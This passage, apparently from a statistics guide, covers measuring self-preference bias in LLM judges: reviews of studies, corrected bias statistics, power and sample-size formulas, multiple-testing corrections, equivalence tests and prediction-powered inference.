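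Noise in the human scores can distort the estimate of self-preference. Suppose the judge's own answers are truly 0.2 better than the others, so their quality should raise the judge's scores by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If half the variation in human scores among comparable answers is noise, the regression estimates b as 0.4 instead of 0.8 and attributes only 0.08 to quality. It counts the remaining 0.08 as self-preference, which raises that estimate from 0.25 to 0.33. If the judge's own answers are worse than the others, the noise makes the estimate too low.

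Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect human scores can inflate their estimates. When they replaced the human scores with scores from LLM judges in a family left out of the comparison, they got similar results. Their formula also assumes that the judge and people value qualities such as length equally. If the judge favors long answers more than people do, the regression can count that as self-preference. But adding length to the formula hardly changed the estimates.

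### Comparing judges on the same answers

A team can also measure same-family preference without human scores by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Awuni and colleagues did this with four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. With 194 prompts, 6 pairs, 2 orders and 4 judge families, the study produced 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures only same-family preference.

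Each comparison has one point of support to give. If a judge changes its choice when the two answers swap places, each answer gets half a point. The obvious statistic stays with one judge and compares families:

naive difference = judge's support for its own family − its average support for the other families

The corrected statistic stays with one family and compares judges:

corrected lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges for the same family

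Each judge's support for the four families adds up to 200%, and the other families' support in the table follows from that total. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Naive difference | Corrected lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
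| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |

The naive statistic makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look impartial, but Qwen also wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Awuni and colleagues estimated each family's ability from wins and losses with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors. Across the four families, the naive statistic correlated with ability at r = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

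The reason is visible if a judge's support for a family is written as 50% + q + t, where q is the family's quality advantage and t is the extra support from this judge. Over the four families, both the q's and the t's of one judge add up to zero. The other three families therefore get 50% − (q + t)/3 on average, and

naive difference = (50% + q + t) − (50% − (q + t)/3) = 4/3 × (q + t)

For a fixed family, the t's of the four judges also add up to zero, so the other three judges give it 50% + q − t/3 on average, and

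corrected lift = (50% + q + t) − (50% + q − t/3) = 4/3 × t

The correction removes the effect of answer quality, which had raised Qwen's naive difference by 8.4 points and lowered Yi's by 8.0. The corrected difference has a correlation of −0.24 with ability.

The overall lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. The naive differences have the same average because the quality advantages cancel out across the four families. They are therefore accurate for the overall size of self-preference, but not for identifying which judges show it.

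The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues repeated the analysis in 72 variants, and the overall lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, the lift fell to 3.7 points. Judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and counting these pairs as ties hides any preference in them. Among pairs where the judge's choice stayed the same, the lift was 21.1 points, but Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as a corrected estimate because some judges contribute many more of these pairs than others.

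Differences in skill between judges can look like same-family preference. A judge that often can't tell two answers apart moves every family's win rate towards 50%, which helps a weak family. This could explain some of Yi's rise from 42.1% with other judges to 49.7% with its own. It can't fully explain Gemma's rise from 45.9% to 54.3%, because random choices alone would not raise a win rate above 50%.

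To check for remaining quality differences, Awuni and colleagues added human labels for 248 pairs to a regression. The same-family term rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. Familiarity is a better candidate for the cause. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the same-family term by 61% in the full data. The researchers do not call familiarity the cause, since some features of a text could make it both more predictable and better liked.

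In the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points, and the 6.7-point lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps. Awuni and colleagues call this "only a scale comparison" because the lift and the leaderboard's win rates are different quantities. The comparison does not show that changing the judge would reorder those ten models. The study also covers only four older open-weight families and open-ended prompts in English.

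### Comparing the ranks that judges give

Newer models show the same pattern in a medical setting. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took 620 real questions from clinicians and had eight models answer all of them, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The main measure is

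Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means the judge ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2 positions.

The overall average bias was +1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and the largest possible value is 7. The table compares the bias with the win rate, which is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. The average rank a judge gives its own answers is 1 + 7 × (1 − win rate). Adding the bias to this gives the approximate average rank that the other judges give those answers.

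| Judge | Win rate of its own answers | Average rank from own judge | Average rank from other judges | Answer Rank Bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 (2.84 to 3.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 (2.12 to 2.33) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 (1.16 to 1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 (0.92 to 1.02) |
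| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 (0.61 to 0.85) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 (0.58 to 0.79) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 (0.53 to 0.76) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.42) |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, but the other judges also rank its answers close to the top. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranks its own answers below the competition, but still higher than the other judges rank them. Scores can mislead as well. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. This can happen when a judge scores everything harshly, and comparing ranks avoids the problem.

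Revealing the authors' names on 200 of the questions reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions, so hiding the names offers little protection against it. Without a scoring guide, the bias was still 1.26 positions on 100 questions. It was smaller in simulated conversations between doctors and patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

Judges also ranked the answers of both models in their family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it does not measure how much judges favour a sibling model alone. Each model answered each question once and each judge ranked the answers once, so the narrow intervals reflect variation between questions but not between repeated runs.

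### What human labels are for

Ansari and colleagues had not completed their review by physicians, yet they could still measure the difference between judges. Human labels cancel out of that difference. Let A be the verdict of the own-family judge on an item, B the verdict of an outside judge on the same item, and H the human label. The judges' errors are A − H and B − H, and

(A − H) − (B − H) = A − B

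The difference between the two judges' errors doesn't depend on the human label, so a team can calculate it for all 100,000 verdicts by having a second judge grade the same answers. More human labels would not make it more precise.

The outside judge may be stricter overall, so the team should compare the two judges on both groups of answers. Suppose the own-family judge passes 90% of its family's answers and 85% of the others, while the outside judge passes 84% and 83%. The judges differ by 6 points on the family's answers and 2 points on the rest, so the own-family judge favours its family by 4 points more than the outside judge does. Three possible sets of human labels lead to very different conclusions about the two judges.

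| Human pass rate: family / others | Own-family judge's tilt | Outside judge's tilt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% / 83% | +4 points | 0 | 4 |
| 90% / 85% | 0 | −4 points | 4 |
| 80% / 83% | +8 points | +4 points | 4 |

In the first row, the own-family judge is biased. In the second, it is accurate and the outside judge underrates the family. In the third, both judges favour the family, and the difference between them shows only half of the own-family judge's bias. The team needs human labels to determine which row applies.

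All LLM judges could realistically share the same bias. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 positions on average. If one model family writes longer answers that people do not find more useful, every LLM judge may overrate that family. Adding more LLM judges would not expose the error, and human graders could expose it only if they judged usefulness without being swayed by length themselves.

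Even without human labels, the rankings show that the eight judges in the medical study placed their own answers too high, by about 1.07 positions on average. They ranked their own answers above 65% of the competing ones on average. In any true ranking, that average would be 50%, because every win for one of the eight answers is a loss for another. The same reasoning applies to Awuni and colleagues, whose judges gave their own families 55.1% support on average when the true figure must be 50%. These averages don't show which judges are at fault, so GPT-5.6 Sol might still be right about its own answers, even though the seven other judges disagree with it.

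### When a model prefers itself for good reason

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can test whether each judge's choices are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. The models that solved more problems were also better judges, and they preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were right.

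Their two main measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct:

legitimate share = own answers picked and correct / all own answers picked

harmful rate = own answers picked although wrong / all pairs in which only the other answer is correct

On the mathematics problems, the strongest Qwen model had a legitimate share of 96.6%. Yet its harmful rate was 86%, meaning it chose itself in 86% of the pairs where it was wrong and the other model was right. Both figures can be high because strong models are seldom wrong. For example, a model might be right in 96 of 100 pairs and pick itself in all 96. If it also picks itself in 86% of the other 4, or about 3.4, its legitimate share is 96/99.4, or 96.6%. These few errors still matter because they all favor the judge's own model. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful rate.

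The 86% may not be self-preference either. A model that can't solve a problem may fail to recognise the right solution, no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

self-preference = probability of choosing its own inferior answer − probability of choosing another model's inferior answer

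On a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers about 33%, a self-preference of 4.9 points. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Self-preference did not always disappear in larger models, and for Qwen2.5-32B, 11.9 of the original 22.3 points remained.

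Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with 16 models, and about half of the results lost statistical significance with the control. In their introduction, they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but in the abstract they use the same number for a different quantity, so the exact share is doubtful. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concludes from this and similar work that most reported self-preference may come from measurement flaws.

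That conclusion applies less to the studies that compare judges on the same answers, since a hard question is equally hard to answer well whoever grades it. But in these studies, a judge that has learned a false claim will both repeat it in its own answers and mark it correct when grading. The higher scores then come from making the same mistake twice, not from a preference for its own text. The effect on a team's model rankings is similar, because the judge's family gets credit it does not deserve.

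Some judges even appear to disfavour themselves. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other LLMs had scored as about equally good. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when other models had written the pair. The difference was highest for LongCat-Flash-Chat (74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points) and lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points). Eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were close to zero.

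These values may reflect more than self-preference. The paper counts each pair by other models once in each direction, so the second rate is half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses consistently. Subtracting it corrects for a judge's inconsistency but not for a style that most judges like or dislike. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, may have rejected its own answers for reasons that other judges would share. The pairs also may not be equal in quality. When human experts grouped difficult cases by quality, they agreed with the LLM scores on 79.8% of pairs.

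Self-preference is smallest where the judge can check an answer against a known solution. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave judges the correct answers to questions about a text. Among the answers that did not match the correct one word for word, they counted those that a model accepted when judging its own work but all six other judges rejected. The share was 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and below 1% for three other models. Such a strict criterion can miss a small self-preference. When they also counted answers that one of the six other judges accepted, Llama's share rose to 12.0%, while the other three stayed at about 2% or less.

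## How many human labels a small self-preference requires

Awuni and colleagues measured same-family lifts averaging 6.7 percentage points, and the smallest, for the Llama judge, was 3.4. A spot check can detect a lift of that size only if the sampling error is clearly smaller, and in a sample of a few hundred that error is several points.

Let V be the variance of the result on a single item. The average over n items then has a standard error (SE) of √(V/n). A two-sided test at the 5% significance level reports a bias when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the judge has a true bias δ, the estimates scatter around δ, and 80% of them are above δ − 0.84 × SE. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold of the test:

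δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE

The bias therefore has to be 2.80 standard errors, and inserting √(V/n) for SE gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives the same formula for comparing two models on a benchmark. In its example, V is 1/9 and detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. If the number of items is fixed, the formula can be solved for the minimum detectable bias:

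δ = 2.80 × √(V/n)

A team that only wants to detect whether a judge favors its own model family can use a one-sided test, which lowers the critical value from 1.96 to 1.645 and needs 21% fewer items. The figures below are for two-sided tests because some judges underrate their own family.

In the simplest case, the team knows that the two answers in each pair are equally good, so an unbiased judge would pick its own family's answer in 50% of pairs. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With 300 pairs, the minimum detectable bias is 8.1 points, or a judge that picks its own family's answer about 58% of the time. Detecting a bias of 6.7 points takes about 440 pairs, 3.4 points about 1,700, and 1 point about 19,600.

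Detecting a bias of 3.4 points takes about four times as many pairs as detecting one of 6.7 points, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the formula to 40 comparisons between language models on public benchmarks. All 23 comparisons with a gap above 5 points had enough questions for 80% power, and none of the seven with a gap of 2 points or less did.

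### Comparing the judge and people on the same pairs

Usually nobody knows how often the judge's family should win, so people have to grade the pairs too. Let d be +1 if the judge picks its own family's answer and the human picks the other, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they agree. The average of d is the estimated self-preference. Its square is 1 for every disagreement and 0 otherwise, so the variance is

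V = discordance rate − δ²

For a small bias, δ² is negligible and the variance is roughly the discordance rate. Pairs on which the judge and human agree carry no information about the direction of the bias. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains the same point for comparisons between two systems.

If the judge and the human disagree on 30% of 300 pairs, there are 90 disagreements. A bias of 3.4 points would split them 50 to 40 on average. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, compares the split with tosses of a fair coin, and 90 tosses split at least as unevenly as 50 to 40 about one time in three. The minimum detectable bias is 8.9 points, or a split of about 58 to 32.

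| Discordance rate | Detectable with 300 pairs | Pairs for 6.7 points | For 3.4 points | For 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 points | 175 | 680 | 7,850 |
| 20% | 7.2 points | 350 | 1,360 | 15,700 |
| 30% | 8.9 points | 525 | 2,040 | 23,500 |
| 40% | 10.2 points | 700 | 2,720 | 31,400 |

Published discordance rates for pairwise choices vary widely. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 disagreed with people on fewer than 20% of pairs. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the panel of judges disagreed with the agreed human label on 43%. At a discordance rate of 30%, detecting a bias of 3.4 points takes 102 hours of grading at three minutes per pair.

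The discordance rate can matter more than the size of the gap. In Kotawala's data on two neighbouring pairs of models on a leaderboard, one pair differed by 1.18 points and needed about 1,700 questions. The other differed by 1.88 points but needed about 5,800, because its models disagreed far more often.

Having people and the judge grade the same pairs also saves work. If they graded separate random samples, the two variances of about 0.25 would add up to 0.5, and detecting 3.4 points would take about 3,400 pairs in each sample. Kotawala warns that common power calculators are made for separate samples and that a plausible-looking adjustment for paired data gives about half the correct number. For win rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the adjustment gives 515 pairs, but the correct number is 1,028.

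*Beyond the Surface* checked its supposedly unbiased "gold judge" against people on 100 pairs. The gold judge preferred the larger of two Llama models in 66% of pairs, people preferred it in 63%, and the two agreed on 74% of pairs. The paper concludes that the gold judge is reliable. But because the two disagreed on 26% of pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −7 to +13 points, and the check had 80% power only for differences of at least 14 points.

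Grader mistakes can distort the human win rate, and adding more pairs does not correct this. Suppose the judge's family is better in 65% of pairs, and graders choose the wrong answer in 17% of pairs at random. The graders then prefer the family in only 60% of pairs. A perfect judge would appear to favour its family by 5 points, and a larger audit would make that false finding more statistically significant. Related items, by contrast, can be handled by multiplying the number of pairs by the design effect.

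### Separating self-preference from general generosity

When the judge grades answers one at a time, it may simply be more generous than people. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), judges from three model families decided whether AI reviewers had found errors in scientific papers. According to the paper, a judge that labels errors "detected" more often than the others would seem to favour its own family even if it treated all families alike.

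The audit therefore needs answers from other families as a comparison:

tilt = (judge's pass rate − human pass rate, own family) − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate, other families)

Each of the two differences has its own random error, so their variances add. With 150 answers in each group and a discordance rate of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3/150 + 0.3/150), or 6.3 points, so the minimum detectable bias is about 18 points. Detecting a bias of 3.4 points takes about 4,070 answers in each group.

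| | Win rate against a known 50% | Judge and human on the same pairs | Own family against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable with 300 items in total | 8.1 points | 8.9 points | 17.7 points |
| Items for 6.7 points | 440 | 525 | 1,050 in each group |
| Items for 3.4 points | 1,700 | 2,040 | 4,070 in each group |
| Items for 1 point | 19,600 | 23,500 | 47,100 in each group |

The contrast takes four times as many checks as the comparison on the same pairs, because it has two groups and each must be twice as large. For a tilt of one point, people would have to regrade 94,200 of the 100,000 verdicts. If the claim is only about this batch, the small-batch correction lowers the number to about 48,500.

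Pass/fail verdicts on clear-cut questions usually have a much lower discordance rate. Judges A, B and C from the running example disagree with people on only 5% of verdicts, so 150 checks in each group can detect a tilt of 7.2 points and would almost certainly reveal Judge C's 10-point tilt. Detecting a one-point tilt would still take 7,850 checks in each group, or 785 hours in total.

Pairwise comparisons remove the effect of a judge's general generosity, because the judge has to choose one of two answers, but they don't remove a taste that many judges share, such as a liking for long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model than people do and subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. If all judges grade the same comparisons, the human labels cancel out in the subtraction, so collecting more would not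 help. More labels would not help *GAUGE* (2026) either, because it compared two judges directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored AI agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and on a 7-point scale the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents.

### The power analysis in the medical study

Ansari and colleagues calculated the sample size for their study of medical answers in advance. They chose 90% power, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and raises the squared factor from 7.8 to 10.5. To distinguish a win rate of 65% from 50%, they needed about 114 observations. The formula gives almost the same number:

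10.5 × 0.25 / 0.15² = 117

They needed about 119 observations to detect a standardised effect of 0.30 in the difference between the judges' scores, which means an average difference of 0.30 standard deviations. V is 1 in these units, so the formula gives 10.5/0.30², which is again 117, and a small-sample correction adds the other two.

The calculation is correct, but a 65% win rate is 15 points above 50%, more than twice the average lift in Awuni and colleagues' study.

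| Win rate to distinguish from 50% | Observations for 90% power |
|---|---|
| 65% | 117 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56.7% | 585 |
| 53.4% | 2,270 |
| 51% | 26,300 |

The study's 620 questions are enough to distinguish a win rate of 56.5% from 50%, and its 200 simulated consultations are enough to distinguish 61.5% from 50%. But an individual judge's fair win rate depends on how good its answers are, so 50% is the wrong baseline for it.

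The study's main measure avoids this problem by comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer. For the judge with the smallest bias, Qwen 3.8 27B, the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 positions. Detecting its bias of 0.32 positions with 90% power would take about 150 questions, so 620 were more than enough and 119 would have been slightly too few.

These observations are all verdicts from LLM judges, which are cheap to collect. A team that collected 114 human labels for its own audit would have 90% power only to detect a bias of about 17 points or larger, assuming a discordance rate of 30%.

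### When a result is not significant

The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the judge had no bias. A result is significant at the 5% level if its p-value is below 0.05. A high p-value can mean that the judge is unbiased or that the audit was too small. With 300 pairs and 30% disagreement, an audit misses a bias of 3.4 points 81% of the time.

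Qwen 3.8 27B's bias was clearly above zero across all 620 medical questions, at 0.32 positions. In a smaller test of 100 questions without a scoring guide, its estimated bias was +0.16 positions, and it was the only one of the eight judges whose interval (−0.04 to +0.35) included zero. That interval also includes 0.32, so the smaller test gives no reason to think the bias had disappeared.

Two nearly equal gaps in ratings can have very different p-values. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate sets of story elements that they and other models had selected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated its own selections 0.52 points higher than other models' selections (p = 0.35), and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher (p < 0.001). Neither gap is corrected for the quality of the selections. Anyone who sorted the judges by significance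 would call DeepSeek-V4-Pro neutral and Claude Opus 4.7 biased.

*CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models with judges from several developers, makes this mistake. It reports a same-family preference of +0.04 on clinical reasoning, with a 95% interval from −0.00 to +0.08, and −0.04 in two other fields. The paper concludes that no systematic preference remains and takes this as evidence that mixing developers works. But the clinical reasoning interval excludes almost all negative values, and a bias of 0.08, twice the estimate, fits the data about as well as no bias.

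*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) rules out self-preference as an explanation for its results because none of three model families showed a significant effect on 405 items. For the family most important to its argument, the estimate was +0.028 standard deviations (p = 0.58). If the test statistic is roughly normal, these figures imply a standard error of about 0.05, so the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.14 standard deviations or more. Whether this is enough to rule out self-preference depends on the size of the results it might explain.

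Publishing the minimum detectable bias along with a null result would let readers judge this for themselves. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, gives the minimum detectable difference between models for each benchmark, ranging from 0.008 to 0.087. The minimum is a matter of convention, though, and an audit can sometimes detect smaller effects. It still has 50% power to detect an effect 70% as large as the minimum.

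### Why small audits exaggerate the bias they find

With 300 pairs and a discordance rate of 30%, the standard error is 3.2 points, so only estimates more than 6.2 points from zero are significant. If the true bias is 3.4 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.8 times the true value.

| True bias | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate in the right direction |
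|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 7.5 points |
| 3.4 points | 19% | 7.9 points |
| 6.7 points | 56% | 8.9 points |
| 8.9 points | 80% | 10.0 points |

The averages in the last column are so similar that a significant estimate of 8 points is little help in telling whether the true bias is 1 point or 7. When the true bias is 1 point, nearly one in five significant results has the wrong sign, so the judge appears to disfavour its own family.

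Awuni and colleagues' work shows how this selection can distort a summary. They repeated their experiment with smaller judges, using 66 prompts instead of 194.

| Family | Lift in the main study | Lift in the smaller rerun (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 8.4 points | 11.5 (6.6 to 16.6) |
| Yi 1.5 | 7.6 points | 8.3 (4.2 to 12.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 points | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.4 points | 3.1 (0.0 to 6.2) |

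All four families had a significant lift in the main study, but only Gemma and Yi did in the rerun. Those two averaged 9.9 points in the rerun, while all four averaged 6.6, nearly the same as the main study's 6.7. Reporting only the significant families would have overstated the average lift by half. Some of the changes in lift between the two studies may be real, since the rerun used different judges.

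*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for biases that language models do not mention. Its typical tests used 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and had a minimum detectable effect of 4 to 5 points, but the effects it reports average 3.4 points. According to the paper, the smallest ones came from larger samples or less strict tests. Even so, an average below the typical detectable effect suggests that some of the estimates are too high.

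An audit with a barely significant result is also too small to reliably detect a gap of the size it observed. Kotawala points out that when the p-value is 0.049, the sample is about half the size needed to detect such a gap with 80% power, because (1.96/2.80)² is 0.49. One leaderboard gap of 0.46 points, based on 10,042 questions, had a p-value of 0.049 in an approximate test and 0.054 in an exact one.

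The smallest human checks can reveal only very large biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether LLM judges prefer formatted text more than people do. Two human readers compared 30 pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, and the paper describes all four as biased. If a judge and the readers disagree on 30% of pairs, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 20 points with 30 pairs. A 17-point gap could therefore be chance, though a 40-point gap is convincing.

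To avoid exaggeration, a team can report every estimate with its interval, significant or not. To get a better figure for a bias that stood out, the team should measure it again on new pairs, since the first estimate is likely to be too high.

### Testing many families and criteria

A team that tests judges from four families on five criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness, runs 20 tests. If no judge is biased and the tests are independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

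The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests has to be significant at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, so detecting the same effect takes a larger sample.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Level for each test | Pairs for 3.4 points at 30% discordance |
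|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2,040 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.25% | 2,890 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 3,450 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 3,880 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.125% | 4,300 |

Correcting for even 40 tests only about doubles the required sample; Kotawala puts the factor at 2.11. Dividing the sample among families has a larger effect. With 300 pairs spread over four families, each family has 75, and the minimum detectable bias rises from 8.9 to 17.7 points before any correction and to 21 points after it. The five criteria don't divide the sample, because people can grade each pair on all of them.

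Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and finds more real effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Ansari and colleagues used it to test whether revealing the authors' names changed each judge's bias. After correction, only Claude Opus 5's change of −0.11 positions was significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's change was more than twice as large, at −0.24, but its corrected p-value was 0.063, so the results don't show that Claude was the only judge affected by names.

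Awuni and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%, while Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm. The method suits a first search across many judges if the team plans to check the findings.

Arawjo considers Bonferroni too conservative for most model evaluations, because comparisons that share the same items tend to rise and fall together. A team can also reduce the number of tests. To find out whether self-preference changes with conversation length, Ansari and colleagues tested three changes jointly instead of one at a time. In an audit with only 300 labels, it is best to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

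### Showing that the bias is small

To claim that a judge is practically unbiased, a team needs an equivalence test. The team chooses a margin, for example 2 points, and then uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level to rule out a bias of +2 points or more and a bias of −2 points or less. Both tests pass when the 90% confidence interval for the bias lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

Suppose the true bias is zero. The test succeeds if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors inside both margins. For 80% power, the estimate may fall too close to either margin only 10% of the time, which requires another 1.28 standard errors:

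n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × V / margin²

In the simplest case, where V = 0.25, detecting a margin of 2 points takes about 5,350 pairs. Comparing the judge with a human on the same pairs, at 30% discordance, takes about 6,420 pairs, or 321 hours of grading. Contrasting the judge's own model family with others takes about 12,850 answers in each group.

Three hundred pairs are too few to support the claim. Even if the estimate were zero, the 90% interval would be ±4.7 points in the simplest case and ±5.2 points at 30% discordance.

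A small real bias makes the test much harder to pass. If the judge favours its own family by 1 point, that bias is within the margin, but the estimates centre only 1 point below the upper limit, so the simplest case takes about 15,500 pairs instead of 5,350.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tests whether models prefer their own descriptions to those of other models. It reanalyses 21,828 choices from an earlier study, in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The pooled preference was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, a one-sided upper bound of 4.2 and a minimum detectable effect of 3.4. Żatuchin concludes that the data would almost certainly have revealed a preference of 10 points but cannot show whether there is one of 3 points or less. The data would support an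 equivalence claim that the average preference is within 5 points of zero, but not within 2.

His analysis also shows a limit of the sample-size formula. A regression on the individual choices, which allowed for correlation between choices about the same item, made the pooled preference look highly significant, at 3.9 standard errors. But results varied across combinations of writer and judge about four times as much as random sampling of choices would explain, and collecting more choices per combination does not reduce that extra variation. Żatuchin calculates that a study with five models and 200 choices per combination has 66% power to detect a preference of 5 points. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 per combination increases the power to 85%. Using eight models with 200 choices per combination gives roughly the same power, with 12,800 choices in total instead of 75,000.

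Individual judges can also be biased when the average self-preference is near zero. After correcting for quality and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found an average self-preference of 0.003 points on its 7-point scale, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. That interval would pass an equivalence test with a fairly narrow margin. But the paper estimates that self-preference varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. The narrow interval is for the average of eight judges, so it doesn't show that any one of them is unbiased.

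The margin should depend on what the verdicts are for. A margin of 2 points may be fine for deciding whether a model is good enough to release, but it is too wide for a leaderboard like the one Awuni and colleagues studied, where the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points. A margin of 1 point takes about 21,400 pairs in the simplest case, and about 25,700 when people and the judge grade the same pairs and disagree on 30% of them.

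## What the judge's own verdicts can add to a small human sample

An audit with 300 human labels leaves 99,700 verdicts that no person has checked. These verdicts contain some information about the answers, so a team can use them in place of human labels it can't afford when estimating what share of the answers is bad. They help much less, or not at all, in estimating how often the judge is wrong or whether it favours answers from its own model family.

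### Averaging all verdicts and subtracting the judge's error

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. Suppose 20% of the 100,000 answers are truly bad and the judge is wrong on 5% of them all. The team first finds that the judge flags 21% of all the answers. It then compares the judge's verdicts with the human labels on the 300 answers that people checked. The judge is wrong on 15 of these, flagging 9 good answers and passing 6 bad ones. It therefore flags 3 too many out of 300, or 1 percentage point. Subtracting this from 21% gives an estimate of 20%.

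estimate = average of all verdicts − average of (judge − human) on the labelled sample

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate as a sum of two terms:

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − human)/n

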